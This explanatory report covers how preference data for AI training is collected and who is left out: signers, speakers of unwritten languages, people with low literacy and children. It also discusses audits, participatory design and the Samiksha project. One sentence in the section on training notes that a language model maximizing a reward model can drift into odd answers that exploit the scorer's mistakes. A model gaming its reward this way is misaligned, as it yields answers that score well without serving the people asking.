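# Eliciting preferences from users who cannot easily give written feedback

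## How preference training works and what it asks of a rater

In AI training, preference elicitation means asking people which of a model's outputs is better and then adjusting the model to fit their choices. Companies that build chatbots have done this since the early 2020s. The people who judge the outputs are called raters, and some are paid while others volunteer. They usually read two texts on a screen and mark a point on a scale, and they often type a sentence or two of explanation.

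Many people cannot give written feedback, or cannot give it in their own language. This is especially hard for Deaf people whose main language is a sign language, speakers of languages with no script in common use, people who read and write very little, and children. Collecting these groups' preferences requires changing the task, and which parts can change depends on how training uses a rater's choice.

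### From a choice to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large amount of text. This makes it fluent, but its answers may not be useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to make them more useful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a paper from OpenAI, set out the three stages that developers still typically follow. In the first, 40 contractors hired through a screening test wrote example answers to prompts (the requests a user types), and the team trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to imitate them. In the second, the contractors ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000 prompts. The team used those rankings to train a reward model, which scores an answer to a prompt with a single number, higher for answers the contractors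 would probably prefer. In the third, the language model answered some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer without human judges, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to produce higher-scoring answers.

The effect was large enough that contractors preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues also stated that the model was trained to match the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their own contractors and researchers. Most of the prompts were in English.

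The method uses comparisons because comparing answers is easier than writing them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public collection of chatbot conversations with users' ratings. A user asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political offices change hands, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second, longer answer, and didn't need to be able to write a reply like it to make that choice.

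To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same main title as the survey, starts from the assumption that every item has a hidden positive strength. The chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is the exponential of a score r, a little algebra gives:

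P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater will pick A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, since only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

Training then penalizes the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the total penalty over all pairs. In this basic form, the model gives an output the same score for every rater, though in some versions the score varies by rater.

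A reward model is reliable only for answers fairly similar to those it was trained on. If a language model is trained only to maximize the reward model's score, it can drift into odd answers that score well because of the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore reduce the score by a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for a separate reward model. The method keeps a frozen copy of the starting model and defines an answer's score as a constant times the logarithm of a ratio, the answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the copy. The exact score has another term that takes a great deal of computation, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference between the two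 answers' scores. The language model can therefore be trained directly on pairs. Each step makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, and the change is larger when the model's current scores put the two in the wrong order. Raters still choose between two outputs for the same prompt, as they do when there is a separate reward model.

Both methods need only a person's choice between two outputs. Even when raters mark an eight-point scale, as Lambert observes of some early work, developers reduce the answer to which output the rater preferred. That output doesn't have to be correct, only better than the other one. The basic formula doesn't include a typed reason or depend on whether the rater read, heard or watched the outputs. Any need to read or write comes from how companies collect the choices.

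### One ordinary comparison

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a good example because it includes the annotator instructions along with the data. The dataset, collected for the chip company NVIDIA, contains 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators, with three to five people judging each pair.

An annotator first reads the guidelines, which list eleven kinds of task to flag and skip, five qualities to score from 1 to 5 (correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness), and the order in which those qualities should decide the preference. The annotator then reads the conversation so far, which averages 2,638 characters, and two answers, which average 1,695 each. That makes about 6,000 characters, or roughly a thousand words of English, and many items are far longer. The annotator has to keep the first answer in mind while reading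 the second, although it is easy to glance back at text. Finally, the annotator records a preference on a six-step scale that runs from "Response 1 is much better" to the reverse. The scale has no midpoint for a tie, but there is a separate option for when neither answer is valid.

The annotator then writes a reason for the preference in 10 to 50 English words. The full assignment also requires 50 to 250 words on the helpfulness of each answer, for a total of 110 to 550 words per comparison. The sentences must be complete and free of spelling and grammar mistakes. They must also open with a set phrase and avoid expressions such as "I think that". Wang and colleagues searched the reasons for keywords and found that about half the preferences had to do with correctness, about half with coherence and nearly a third with length. A collector who drops the written reason loses this kind of evidence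 unless something else supplies it.

Some ways of collecting preferences ask less of the rater. Lambert describes chat applications that show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single answer, and a public site, Arena, where visitors pick the better of two answers or declare a tie. These methods remove the typing and most of the instructions, but even a thumbs-up or thumbs-down depends on the person having read the answer.

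Researchers often recruit raters through online platforms, and joining one can be a barrier. Prolific, a large platform, admits only people over 18 who live in a listed country, and the listed countries are mostly members of the OECD, a group of mainly rich economies. It does not allow studies with children. New members must give details that match an official ID and verify a mobile number from the country where they live. These checks protect researchers against fake accounts, but they also exclude people without ID or a phone, including those who could judge the comparisons well.

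Developers also need preference data quickly. They want judgments on outputs from the model they are currently training, or a close relative, because different models write differently. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly batches, and a small one costs about $500,000. Data that does not fit the buyer's existing systems tends to become outdated before anyone can use it. Collecting data through recordings and visits is slow, which makes it hard to fit into such a schedule.

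### Four groups, four different obstacles

A signer who reads English or Hindi is often reading a second language, because sign languages are natural languages with a structure unlike that of the spoken languages around them. The scripts that exist for sign languages serve mainly for transcription, and no others are in wide use, according to the *FAQs (Frequently Asked Questions)* of Ethnologue, a standard catalogue of the world's languages. Playing the answers aloud does not help, so in an ordinary comparison such a signer must read a thousand words in the second language and then write faultless sentences in it.

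Nobody has an official count of deaf people. The World Federation of the Deaf, in its *Frequently asked questions*, estimates that more than 70 million belong to signing deaf communities, and counts over 200 national sign languages. The United Nations, on its page for the 2026 International Day of Sign Languages, gives more than 300 sign languages and says that over 80% of deaf people live in developing countries, where Prolific mostly does not recruit. A much larger figure, 430 million, also circulates, but it counts people with hearing loss, whether or not they sign. The federation says it covers everyone with any hearing loss, however small, while the UN, citing the World Health Organization, says it covers people who need rehabilitation for disabling hearing loss. The UN's description looks right, since the UN also expects nearly 2.5 billion people to have some degree of hearing loss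 by 2050.

Speakers of unwritten languages cannot compare written answers in their own language, however much schooling they have, because there is no text to show them. *Unsung Challenges of Building and Deploying Language Technologies* (Joshi, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) discusses Gondi, which has nearly 3 million speakers in central and southern India and no official script. A Gondi speaker who reads Hindi well could compare two Hindi answers, but whether that preference carries over to spoken Gondi is an open question. Prolific's list of countries does not include India, and the multilingual part of *HelpSteer3-Preference* covers only 13 languages, all widely used, with Chinese making up 30% of the data.

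Ethnologue counts 7,159 living languages, of which 4,153 have a developed writing system, so about 3,000 are probably unwritten. It gives no total for the speakers of these languages, some of which have a few dozen speakers and others, like Gondi, millions. The count of 3,000 probably also understates the problem, because a language can have an alphabet that hardly anyone uses. The line between written and unwritten is blurred even for Gondi, since local people at a workshop run by the charity Pratham Books translated about 200 children's books into it using the script of Hindi.

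For people with low literacy, the text exists, often in their own language, but they cannot read it or type a response without help. At least 739 million people lacked basic literacy skills in 2024, according to *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*, from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), and most of them live in sub-Saharan Africa and Central and Southern Asia. To Vima (2026), a Greek newspaper, reports that the count covers people aged 15 and over and that about 466 million of them are women. The number who would struggle with the reading a rater has to do is higher. UNESCO, the UN agency behind the figure, treats literacy as a range of skills, and many people who can read a bus timetable or a short message would not get through two long chatbot answers and a page of guidelines.

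Besides reading, users may struggle with the device itself. Joshi and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of phone and computer interfaces and report that text was useless to people who could not read, and that people who could read but were new to the devices made many errors with it. Speech removed the reading problem, but unfamiliarity with the device was often harder to overcome. None of those studies dealt with feedback on AI outputs, but users would very likely have the same difficulty with a rating task on a phone, since it also involves handling a screen.

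Children are by far the largest of the four groups, and the rules exclude them whether or not they could do the task. A fifteen-year-old who reads better than many adults still cannot open a Prolific account. Younger children often cannot read the material either. Four in ten children do not reach minimum proficiency in reading, and 272 million children and adolescents were out of school in 2023, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *International Literacy Day, 8 September 2026* (2026). Even when an adult reads everything aloud, it is hard for a seven-year-old to remember one long answer while listening to another, and then grade the difference on a six-step scale.

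These numbers cannot be added into a total because some people belong to several groups. The 739 million figure covers people aged 15 and over, so it includes some people under 18. The United Nations reports that 95.1 million children aged 5 to 19 have hearing loss, but the share who sign is unknown. A Gondi speaker who never went to school lacks both text in Gondi and the ability to read it. Someone collecting preferences who plans for one group at a time, with recordings for people who read little and video for signers, can still miss a Deaf child who can neither read nor sign fluently.

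### Three things that a new modality can change

Modality is the form of an output or an answer, which can be text, speech, signed video or pictures. Descriptions of a study as "audio" or "video" often don't distinguish between three choices that a collector can make separately: how the rater receives the outputs, how the rater receives the question and its context, and how the rater answers.

In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), one group of Prolific members read pairs of chatbot answers while another group listened to the same words in a synthetic voice. Listeners had to play each answer in full once and could then replay it. But the conversation that led up to the answers appeared only as text, so a person who could not read would have heard both answers without knowing what the user had asked. Listeners rated the answers by moving a slider between "Terrible"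 and "Perfect", and could type their reasons in an optional box. The design is sound for the experiment's purpose, which was to compare listening with reading among adults who knew English. In a follow-up with two groups of 22 and 23 raters, Broukhim and colleagues played the conversation aloud as well, but did not change how raters answered.

The same separation applies to the other groups. A signer might watch the question in sign language but still have to read two answers in English, which is the hardest part of the task. A child might hear two stories from a loudspeaker, get the question from an adult in the room and answer by pointing at a picture. If the children's preferences differ from those of text raters, the cause could be the voice, the adult or the pictures, or children might like different stories. A collector who changed every part of the task at once cannot tell which.

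## Finding out who is missing from the feedback

Before changing the rating task for any group, a collector needs to know which groups the existing task loses, and at which step. The collector can find this out by comparing the people who use a model with the people who rate its outputs, and then counting how many members of each group remain after each step from invitation to finished judgment.

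### Following each group through the steps

To start the comparison, the auditor needs to know each user group's main language, how they use the product (for example, by voice or text), how easily they read, their age and any disability that affects the task. A company can often get the first two from its own records, but it will probably have to run a short survey on literacy and disability.

People who cannot read have little reason to open a text chatbot, so current users are also a filtered group. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, set the recruitment targets for Community Alignment, a large preference dataset from Meta, to match the people who already use generative AI in each country. That target is sensible for a chatbot company, but a group that existing products shut out will be missing from both the target and the raters. An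 audit that compares the two will show no gap, so the auditor should also compare the raters with everyone the company wants to serve.

The next step is to count people at each stage where they can drop out: recruitment (they may never hear of the work or be unable to register), screening, the instructions, the task, and payment. The table uses invented figures for a health-advice service in central India. The service's users type or speak in Hindi or Gondi, and its raters, recruited online, compare written Hindi answers.

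| Group | Share of users | Invited | Passed screening | Passed practice items | Finished and paid | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 1,000 | 700 | 650 | 600 | |
| Reads little | 30% | 240 | 20 | 15 | 12 | Screening |
| Mainly speaks Gondi | 20% | 30 | 20 | 18 | 17 | Recruitment |
| Signer | 1% | 10 | 8 | 2 | 1 | Instructions |
| Over 55 | 10% | 100 | 68 | 62 | 20 | Task or payment |
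| Under 18 | 15% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Recruitment |

The auditor compares each row with the first. Of everyone invited, 70% passed screening, but only 8% of the people who read little did, so the screening test needs to change. Gondi speakers passed every step at about the usual rate. They are scarce in the feedback because they make up 20% of users but received only 3% of the invitations, so an easier test would not help them. Signers passed screening but then failed the practice items, probably because the instructions are in written Hindi. This is a guess based on only ten signers, so the next step is to ask them.

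The over-55s may have stopped because the task was too awkward or the pay too low. A fixed fee based on an expected hour of work pays half as much per hour to someone who needs two. The rows overlap, since a Gondi speaker may also read little, so an auditor with enough data should count the combinations too.

Weighting can correct some of this afterwards. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, compare building a preference dataset to running a survey. They recommend defining the target population, setting quotas, recruiting through several channels, and weighting the answers to match the population, as survey researchers do. In the table, people who read little are 30% of users and 2% of raters, so each of their judgments would get a weight of 15. The single signer would get a weight of 6 and would represent every signing user. Weighting cannot represent the under-18s, because they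 gave no judgments.

### What companies disclose

An outsider can rarely fill in such a table for a commercial model. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, searched the public documentation of six model families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen) for answers to ten questions, including how each company hired, selected and prepared its raters. Nearly all the useful answers came from documents published in 2022 and 2023.

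Those early raters were mostly young graduates. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) compares the published figures. Of OpenAI's 40 contractors, 19 answered a questionnaire about themselves. About three quarters of the 19 were under 35, and 17 had a degree. The 28 people who together supplied more than 80% of Anthropic's feedback all lived in the United States. About seven in ten had a degree, and none was 55 or older.

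For Llama 2, Meta tested applicants for annotation work on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. Chalkidis points out that the tests were for people who wrote example answers, and that Meta did not make clear whether the people who compared answers also took the tests. If they did, none of Meta's roughly 1.4 million comparisons came from people who read and write poorly.

Later documents contain much less. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic wrote only that it works with several platforms that manage data workers. Google wrote that it considers gender, age and ethnicity for "certain" data projects on Gemini. For Gemma and Qwen, Chalkidis found nothing about the raters. Chalkidis suggests that companies may have turned their attention to reasoning and other new abilities, that their methods may have changed little, or that AI judgments may have replaced much of the human feedback.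 The documents for GPT-5 and Claude 4 don't make clear whether the companies used human comparisons at all. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of these companies employs signers or people with little schooling as raters.

Published research datasets are better documented, so their filters are easy to examine. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset on how AI agents handle private information, accepted only Prolific members who were at least 21, had a degree, spoke fluent English, had completed at least 200 earlier tasks and had an approval rate of at least 99%. The rating page also included a box for a typed explanation. If a collector had persuaded Deaf graduates to join Prolific for this study, the requirement for 200 earlier tasks would have excluded all of them.

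### Open datasets and public consultations

Kirk and colleagues built PRISM to bring more kinds of people into AI feedback. Through Prolific, they recruited 1,500 participants born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants had to be 18 or over, fluent in English and using a laptop or desktop, because the task did not work on phones. They typed their own prompts, read up to four answers, rated each one with a slider, and typed an average of 29 words of feedback on the whole conversation. To reduce fatigue, the team told the models to keep answers to 50 words. The answers averaged 89 words, about a third of the length of those in NVIDIA's dataset.

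Only 19 of PRISM's 1,500 participants had no more than primary schooling, and 49 described their English as intermediate or basic. Nine were born in India, and none lived there. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample leans towards white, educated and Western people, and *PLURAL* (2026), a newer dataset on values in different countries, makes the same criticism. The questionnaire covered age, education, religion and much else, but its standard questions did not cover disability. PRISM may well include Deaf participants whom nobody can identify, so an auditor should record their number as "unknown" rather than zero.

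Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Zhang and colleagues hired the raters through a data-labelling company, at $28 to $90 an hour depending on education and country, and the company screened them for some knowledge of English. Raters read four answers at a time in their own language and typed some of the prompts themselves, but they needed English to read the instructions and to write explanations for a share of their choices. The explanations had to be in English because the company's managers wanted to check quality in every country.

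A Hindi speaker with no English could not take part, despite being able to judge the Hindi answers. Zhang and colleagues warn that the data may not represent places where people speak no English. Checkers who read Hindi would have removed this barrier without changing the comparisons.

The quality checks may also have removed good raters. One check used a prompt that asked for a school essay, and only one of the four answers was an essay, so it was fair to almost anyone who could read. Another depended on how well raters explained their choices in English. The team removed more than 350 people who failed several checks, and one ground for removal was suspected use of AI to write explanations. A rater who used a translation tool could easily have been suspected of this.

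The study also lost feedback from older raters and from women in India. Raters over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help over live video calls, and many of their judgments arrived late or incomplete. In India, 69% of raters were men, although the team had aimed for half. Zhang and colleagues report that the labelling company could usually invite the right mix of people, so much of the loss came after the invitation. They ran a second round aimed at the groups they had missed, then picked a subset of 2,215 raters balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

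People can also be among the raters and still have no way to express what they want. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the same five countries, asking them to choose among four answers to everyday requests. The researchers varied the values expressed in three of the four answers. For example, some people prefer a religious answer to a message about grief, and others a secular one. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, their answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

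Sampling four answers from a model in the usual way produced one with traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, 15% of the time. Asking a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. A religious rater who sees four secular answers can choose one of them, but the choice reveals nothing about the rater's religious values. Auditors should therefore check the answers shown to raters as well as who the raters are.

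Public consultations on how AI should behave also limit who can take part. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked roughly 1,000 adults in the United States to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot. The consultation ran on Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can type their own. Participants had to read English, but writing was optional.

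Chalkidis reports that a model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own. Chalkidis also suggests that the exercise is the likely source of a disability rights principle that Anthropic later gave to Claude 3. If so, a general public sample raised the subject of disability, but we can infer little from that about how many disabled people were in it. In 2023, OpenAI gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to test ways of gathering public views. The teams used different methods and participants, so an auditor would have to check each team's age limits, languages and reading demands.

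### A worldwide search for Deaf respondents

Wide recruitment can still bring in very few people. In *Nothing about us without us*, Atwell, Bragg and colleagues (2025) surveyed Deaf and hard-of-hearing people about sign language technology, which is software that recognises, translates or produces signing. Most earlier surveys had covered Western countries or users of American Sign Language, so the team tried to reach people in the rest of the world. Respondents gave opinions about technology and did not compare AI outputs, but anyone collecting preferences would face the same recruiting problem.

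The team wrote to more than 120 people and organisations that work with deaf communities in 35 countries. They posted in 39 Facebook groups, three Reddit forums and on other social networks, and put up flyers at a university that specialises in deaf education. The questionnaire was an online form in nine written languages, with Chinese in two scripts. ChatGPT translated it, and a native speaker checked each translation. The team offered to try to arrange interpretation for anyone who asked, and promised to donate $5 to the World Federation of the Deaf for each of the first 1,000 completed forms.

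Between June 2024 and May 2025, 42 people completed the form. Of these, 21 were Deaf, 12 were hard of hearing and nine were hearing, including four sign language researchers. The youngest respondent was 26. The team counted the Deaf respondents by where they had lived, dividing anyone who had lived on several continents among those continents. This put 11 of the 21 in North America, three and a half in Africa and one in Asia. South America does not appear in the count, although the team had looked for respondents there.

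Atwell and colleagues acknowledge that their channels favoured people with internet access and social media accounts, and that their choice of languages may have excluded others. They also note that using written forms instead of signed ones may have affected how well people understood the questions. After early feedback, the team simplified the consent form for people less comfortable with written language, but the survey stayed in writing. They used Google Translate to read answers in other languages. All four authors are hearing, though all have worked with Deaf colleagues or communities.

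The small response has at least two plausible causes that need different remedies. Some people may have opened the form and given up on the text. If so, signed questions would help, and counting abandoned forms would show the problem. Others may not have wanted to help. In Northeastern University's *Survey finds skepticism of sign language tech among Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing community*, Lori Whynot, a hearing interpreter not involved in the survey, said that researchers have to gain "entry and trust" in a small, close community. Rachel Berman-Kobylarz, a Deaf lecturer who was also not involved, said she would support only companies led by Deaf people. Because a better form will not change the minds of people who decline, an audit should record them separately from people who cannot do the task.

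### Whether the missing people would answer differently

To conclude that a model lacks a group's values because the group is missing from the raters, researchers also need evidence that the group's preferences differ from those of the people who took part.

There is good evidence that who rates the models can affect which one is selected. Kirk and colleagues drew groups of PRISM participants, selected the model each group rated highest on average, and checked how other people had rated that model. In the American sample, all-male groups tended to pick models that suited the population less well than those picked by mixed groups. Groups of 100 white people did slightly better than representative groups for the population on average, but worse for people who were not white.

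Model rankings also varied by region. For example, Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among African participants than overall. This result is weaker than it seems because most of the 118 participants born in Africa came from South Africa, participants chose their own topics, and even random groups of 100 people produced quite different rankings.

Preferences also differ between datasets. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven datasets with sparse autoencoders, neural networks that can break text down into features a person can name. A few of these features accounted for most of what could be predicted about people's choices. Reddit users liked jokes and informal language, while the raters in PRISM and in Anthropic's 2022 dataset disliked them. Visitors to Arena, the public voting site, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic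 answers.

Training on each of these datasets will produce a different model. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, instructions and available answers. The same person may well enjoy a joke on Reddit and give it a low score in a paid rating task, so we cannot attribute the differences to the kinds of people involved.

Zhang and colleagues found contrary evidence in their survey of 15,000 people. They sorted people's choices along two scales that explain much of the difference between countries in surveys of values. On everyday chatbot requests, the scales did not explain differences between countries. People within each of the five countries disagreed widely, and the overall pattern was similar in all of them. For these requests, it would have been wrong to assume that a lack of Indian raters meant Indian values were missing, though perhaps not for questions of religion or abortion.

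Atwell and colleagues have some direct evidence about Deaf people's views. Among Deaf respondents, 81% worried about hearing people making money from sign language technology, compared with 33% of hearing respondents. Poor performance worried 52% of Deaf respondents and 25% of hard-of-hearing respondents, perhaps because captions already work well for many people who are hard of hearing. The gap over money is large, but there were only nine hearing respondents, several of whom work on sign language. These results also concern opinions about an industry, so a developer can't use them to determine which of two chatbot answers a signer would prefer.

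None of these studies had signers, speakers of unwritten languages, children or people who read little judge the same outputs as ordinary text raters. To show directly that the groups' judgments differ, someone collecting feedback would need to give both groups the same outputs in a form each can use, and recruit enough people in each to distinguish a group difference from ordinary disagreement between individuals.

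### What the raters are for

Whether a collector needs to show a difference depends on what the judgments are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extension, evidence and authority.

In extension, raters apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. A typical question is "Which best fits company policy?" Designers can test raters against answers they have labelled themselves and overrule anyone who disagrees. A group missing from the raters is therefore not a problem as long as the designers can judge the outputs. A team without a signer cannot tell whether a signed answer is rude, so it has no judgment for raters to apply. The remedy is to bring signers into the team that sets the standard, because hiring them only as raters would leave the standard unchanged.

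Raters can also supply evidence about something the designers do not know. A few competent speakers may be enough to answer a factual question, such as whether a spoken Gondi answer is grammatical, even if they are not representative of Gondi speakers. To find out what Gondi speakers prefer, the collector needs a representative sample and should keep the spread of answers as well as the majority view. Disagreement about preferences is part of the finding, and Coyne warns against treating agreement as a test of quality in such cases. A missing group leaves a gap in the evidence, which matters most if that group would have answered differently.

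If raters are instead treated as an authority, their choices count because of who they are. Coyne compares such a panel to a "mini-legislature". It needs a random or representative selection of the population, and the designers probably also have to agree to be bound by the result. Leaving a group out is then a fault even if its members would have chosen as everyone else did, just as people denied a vote have a complaint even if the result would have been the same. To fix this, the company has to include the group in the selection and commit to acting on the outcome. Kirk and colleagues concede that they could not give PRISM's participants any power over the models that companies release.

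However, random selection does little for small groups. If about 70 million people belong to signing communities, they make up just under 1% of the world's population, and a random panel of 1,000 would include eight or nine of them, who would probably use several different sign languages. They would lose any majority vote in which the rest of the panel disagreed with them. Coyne accepts that there may be reasons of both evidence and authority to give a minority extra weight, but leaves the amount to further moral argument.

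Coyne advises splitting a judgment into parts and deciding on the raters' role for each. Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to answer patients in sign language. Judging whether the signing is clear calls for evidence, which fluent signers can supply. Judging whether an answer follows the hospital's privacy rules is a matter of extension, and staff can check the raters' work. Deaf patients have a strong claim to authority over whether the system should ever stand in for a human interpreter, a substitution that many respondents to the survey of Deaf people feared.

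## Deciding with a community what to ask and who decides

For most preference datasets, the developer alone decides which judgments go to signers, patients or staff. Participatory design means sharing such decisions with the people a system will affect. In preference collection, those people can help choose the topics, the answers that raters compare, the criteria for a good answer and the rules for keeping recordings.

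Projects describe very different arrangements as working with a community. The simplest way to tell them apart is to ask who decides when the community and the developer disagree. In consultation, the developer asks for views and then decides alone. SignON, a European project to build an app that translates between signed and spoken languages, held public events where staff explained the technology and deaf audiences asked questions. *Lessons in co-creation* (De Meulder, Van Landuyt and Omardeen, 2024) reports that the project plan included no stage for showing people the technology during development, so audiences had only an idea to discuss and gave little concrete feedback.

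In co-design, community members work on the design with the developers while it can still change. *Generating Signed Language Instructions in Large-Scale Dialogue Systems* (2024) describes adding American Sign Language videos to a system that gives instructions in conversation. The developers worked with signers at Gallaudet University, which specialises in deaf education. The signers' feedback influenced the size of the text, video and images, and the choice of what to sign and what to leave as text.

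Under community control, the community makes the final decisions, including whether the project continues. Huffman, Angelini and colleagues (2025) come close to this in *It only needs to work for one of us*, with a small tool shaped by the experience of a Deaf swimmer, who worked with a hearing ally. The tool only had to suit one person, so nobody had to settle a disagreement. A dataset covering thousands of people would need a group that can settle disagreements, and the swimmer's project doesn't show how to set one up.

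### From first contact to results

Suppose the health-advice service in central India has found that it rarely invites Gondi speakers to rate answers, and wants to design a new task with them. An organisation the speakers already trust can make the introductions. The collector should also meet speakers with no tie to that organisation, because its staff may have more schooling than the people they serve.

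These meetings should happen before anyone fixes the budget. The European Union of the Deaf (EUD), a federation of national deaf associations, took part in 13 applications to the funding call that produced SignON, and two succeeded. De Meulder and colleagues found that EUD had a much better chance of influencing the work plan when it joined the early meetings. But there was no grant yet to cover access, so EUD paid for the interpreters itself. A collector who wants early advice should pay for it, even if the project never starts.

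The collector then has to say which decisions are still open. If the company has already chosen the model and the launch date, people should know this before they give up an afternoon. Plain examples help more than technical terms. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* reports that words such as "evals" and "judges" seemed distant to the organisation's local partners, and that concrete situations worked far better.

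One of its examples also shows why the community should help write the criteria. A woman asks a chatbot, in mixed Hindi and English, how to stay safe from a husband who sometimes hits her, without sending him to jail. The chatbot replies in English with the relevant section of the domestic violence law. A rater scoring for correctness could pass this answer, though it ignores her question. A version informed by a helpline counsellor replies in her own mix of languages and offers a confidential 24-hour number. The scenario is an illustration, but a developer with no knowledge of such calls could easily write criteria that miss the difference between the two answers.

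People may find it hard to list criteria on the spot. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 researchers to keep a diary of moments when a chatbot's response did not fit the situation, starting two weeks before workshops where they discussed what had been at stake. The participants used a digital form, but Gondi speakers could probably keep such a diary with voice messages.

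Finally, the two sides should agree on pay, how recordings will be used and what the community will get back. At a minimum, the community should get an account of the results in speech or sign language, including which suggestions the collector rejected and why.

### Samiksha

The most complete example for AI feedback is Samiksha, an Indian project that tests how well chatbots answer everyday questions. Microsoft Research India, the Collective Intelligence Project and Karya, which offers paid digital work to people on low incomes, ran a health pilot between June and August 2025. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes Samiksha as co-designed with civil-society organisations and community members.

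The researchers interviewed representatives of five organisations, four of which already ran chatbots. They drew eight health topics from their notes, including maternal health and care of older relatives. Karya then recruited 15 workers, five native speakers each of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, who wrote 810 questions. One worker asked what to do when older women at home say to breastfeed a baby immediately after birth but the hospital's doctors prevent it. The workers also adapted 260 questions from real chatbot logs into each language. The researchers' sample questions influenced what the workers wrote. For example, several workers asked about rat bites after a sample question about snake bites.

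Three language models answered about half the questions, and 23 raters judged the answers. Twelve of the raters had also written questions. They rated each answer "yes", "somewhat" or "no" on four criteria and recorded a voice note explaining each choice. They also compared answers in pairs, with a "not sure" option, and explained those choices aloud. These comparisons have the same form as reward model training data, but Samiksha used them only for evaluation.

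Two AI models also scored the answers. Their scores correlated with each other at about 0.40, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but with the human scores at only about 0.13. The human raters marked answers down for missing information, subtle errors and poor language that the AI models tended to miss. Disagreement among the human raters would also lower the correlation between human and AI scores, so the AI models' mistakes don't explain the whole gap.

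The organisations had asked for more than the four criteria captured. They wanted a chatbot to ask for missing details before answering, avoid sounding overconfident and consider a woman's family situation. They also disagreed with each other. One favoured a reassuring answer even if it was slightly misleading, while another wanted complete, accurate answers with references. The researchers condensed these requests into clarity and fluency, helpfulness and relevance, accuracy, and completeness and conciseness. These criteria are close to the qualities in NVIDIA's instructions, which no Indian health organisation wrote. A chatbot that first asked for missing details, as the organisations wanted, could lose marks for completeness. This step was a consultation, because the researchers made the final choice.

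Fourteen of the 15 workers had a university-level education, and the other had finished high school. All were between 19 and 36 and had worked for Karya before. The pilot therefore gives some evidence of what educated young speakers of three languages want, but very little about people with low literacy. One worker reported that villagers buy medicine without seeing a doctor, but a graduate's choice between two answers does not show which one those villagers would understand or prefer. Although voice notes spared the workers some typing, they still had to write questions and judge written answers. Several of the organisations' representatives also cautioned, "We cannot speak on behalf of users".

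*Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, describes the expanded project, which included interviews at 14 organisations, about 150,000 human judgments, and 23,785 questions in 11 languages on health, law, education and finance. The team changed the criteria after the pilot. Workers without medical training had struggled to judge whether an answer was correct, so the team instead asked whether they would trust it completely, trust it after checking, or want an expert to check it. The team also added a criterion for understanding of the local context, and cut the spoken explanations from four to one because workers found them difficult and slow.

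The models differed most on the new local context criterion, where the best scored 0.30 higher than the worst on a scale from 1 to 3. Ordinary users can answer the question now that it asks about trust instead of accuracy. But a fluent, wrong answer can score well, so an expert still needs to check the facts.

In the pilot, workers received 10 rupees for each question they wrote and 20 for each evaluation. The five organisations received nothing. Hamna and colleagues wrote that they would pay organisations as the work expanded, but the organisations in the larger round were not paid either. Karya has paid its workers $3.2 million in total, according to its *End of The Year 2025* (2025). That is about $24 for each of the 134,565 people who have joined, though many of them have probably done few tasks.

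Karya presented the results at a roundtable in Bengaluru in December 2025. The invitation (Luma, 2025) describes a meeting of policymakers, technologists, civil society and funders. Such a meeting may influence policy, but a worker in Kerala would need a report in Malayalam to learn what happened to the answers.

### Pairing signers with practitioners

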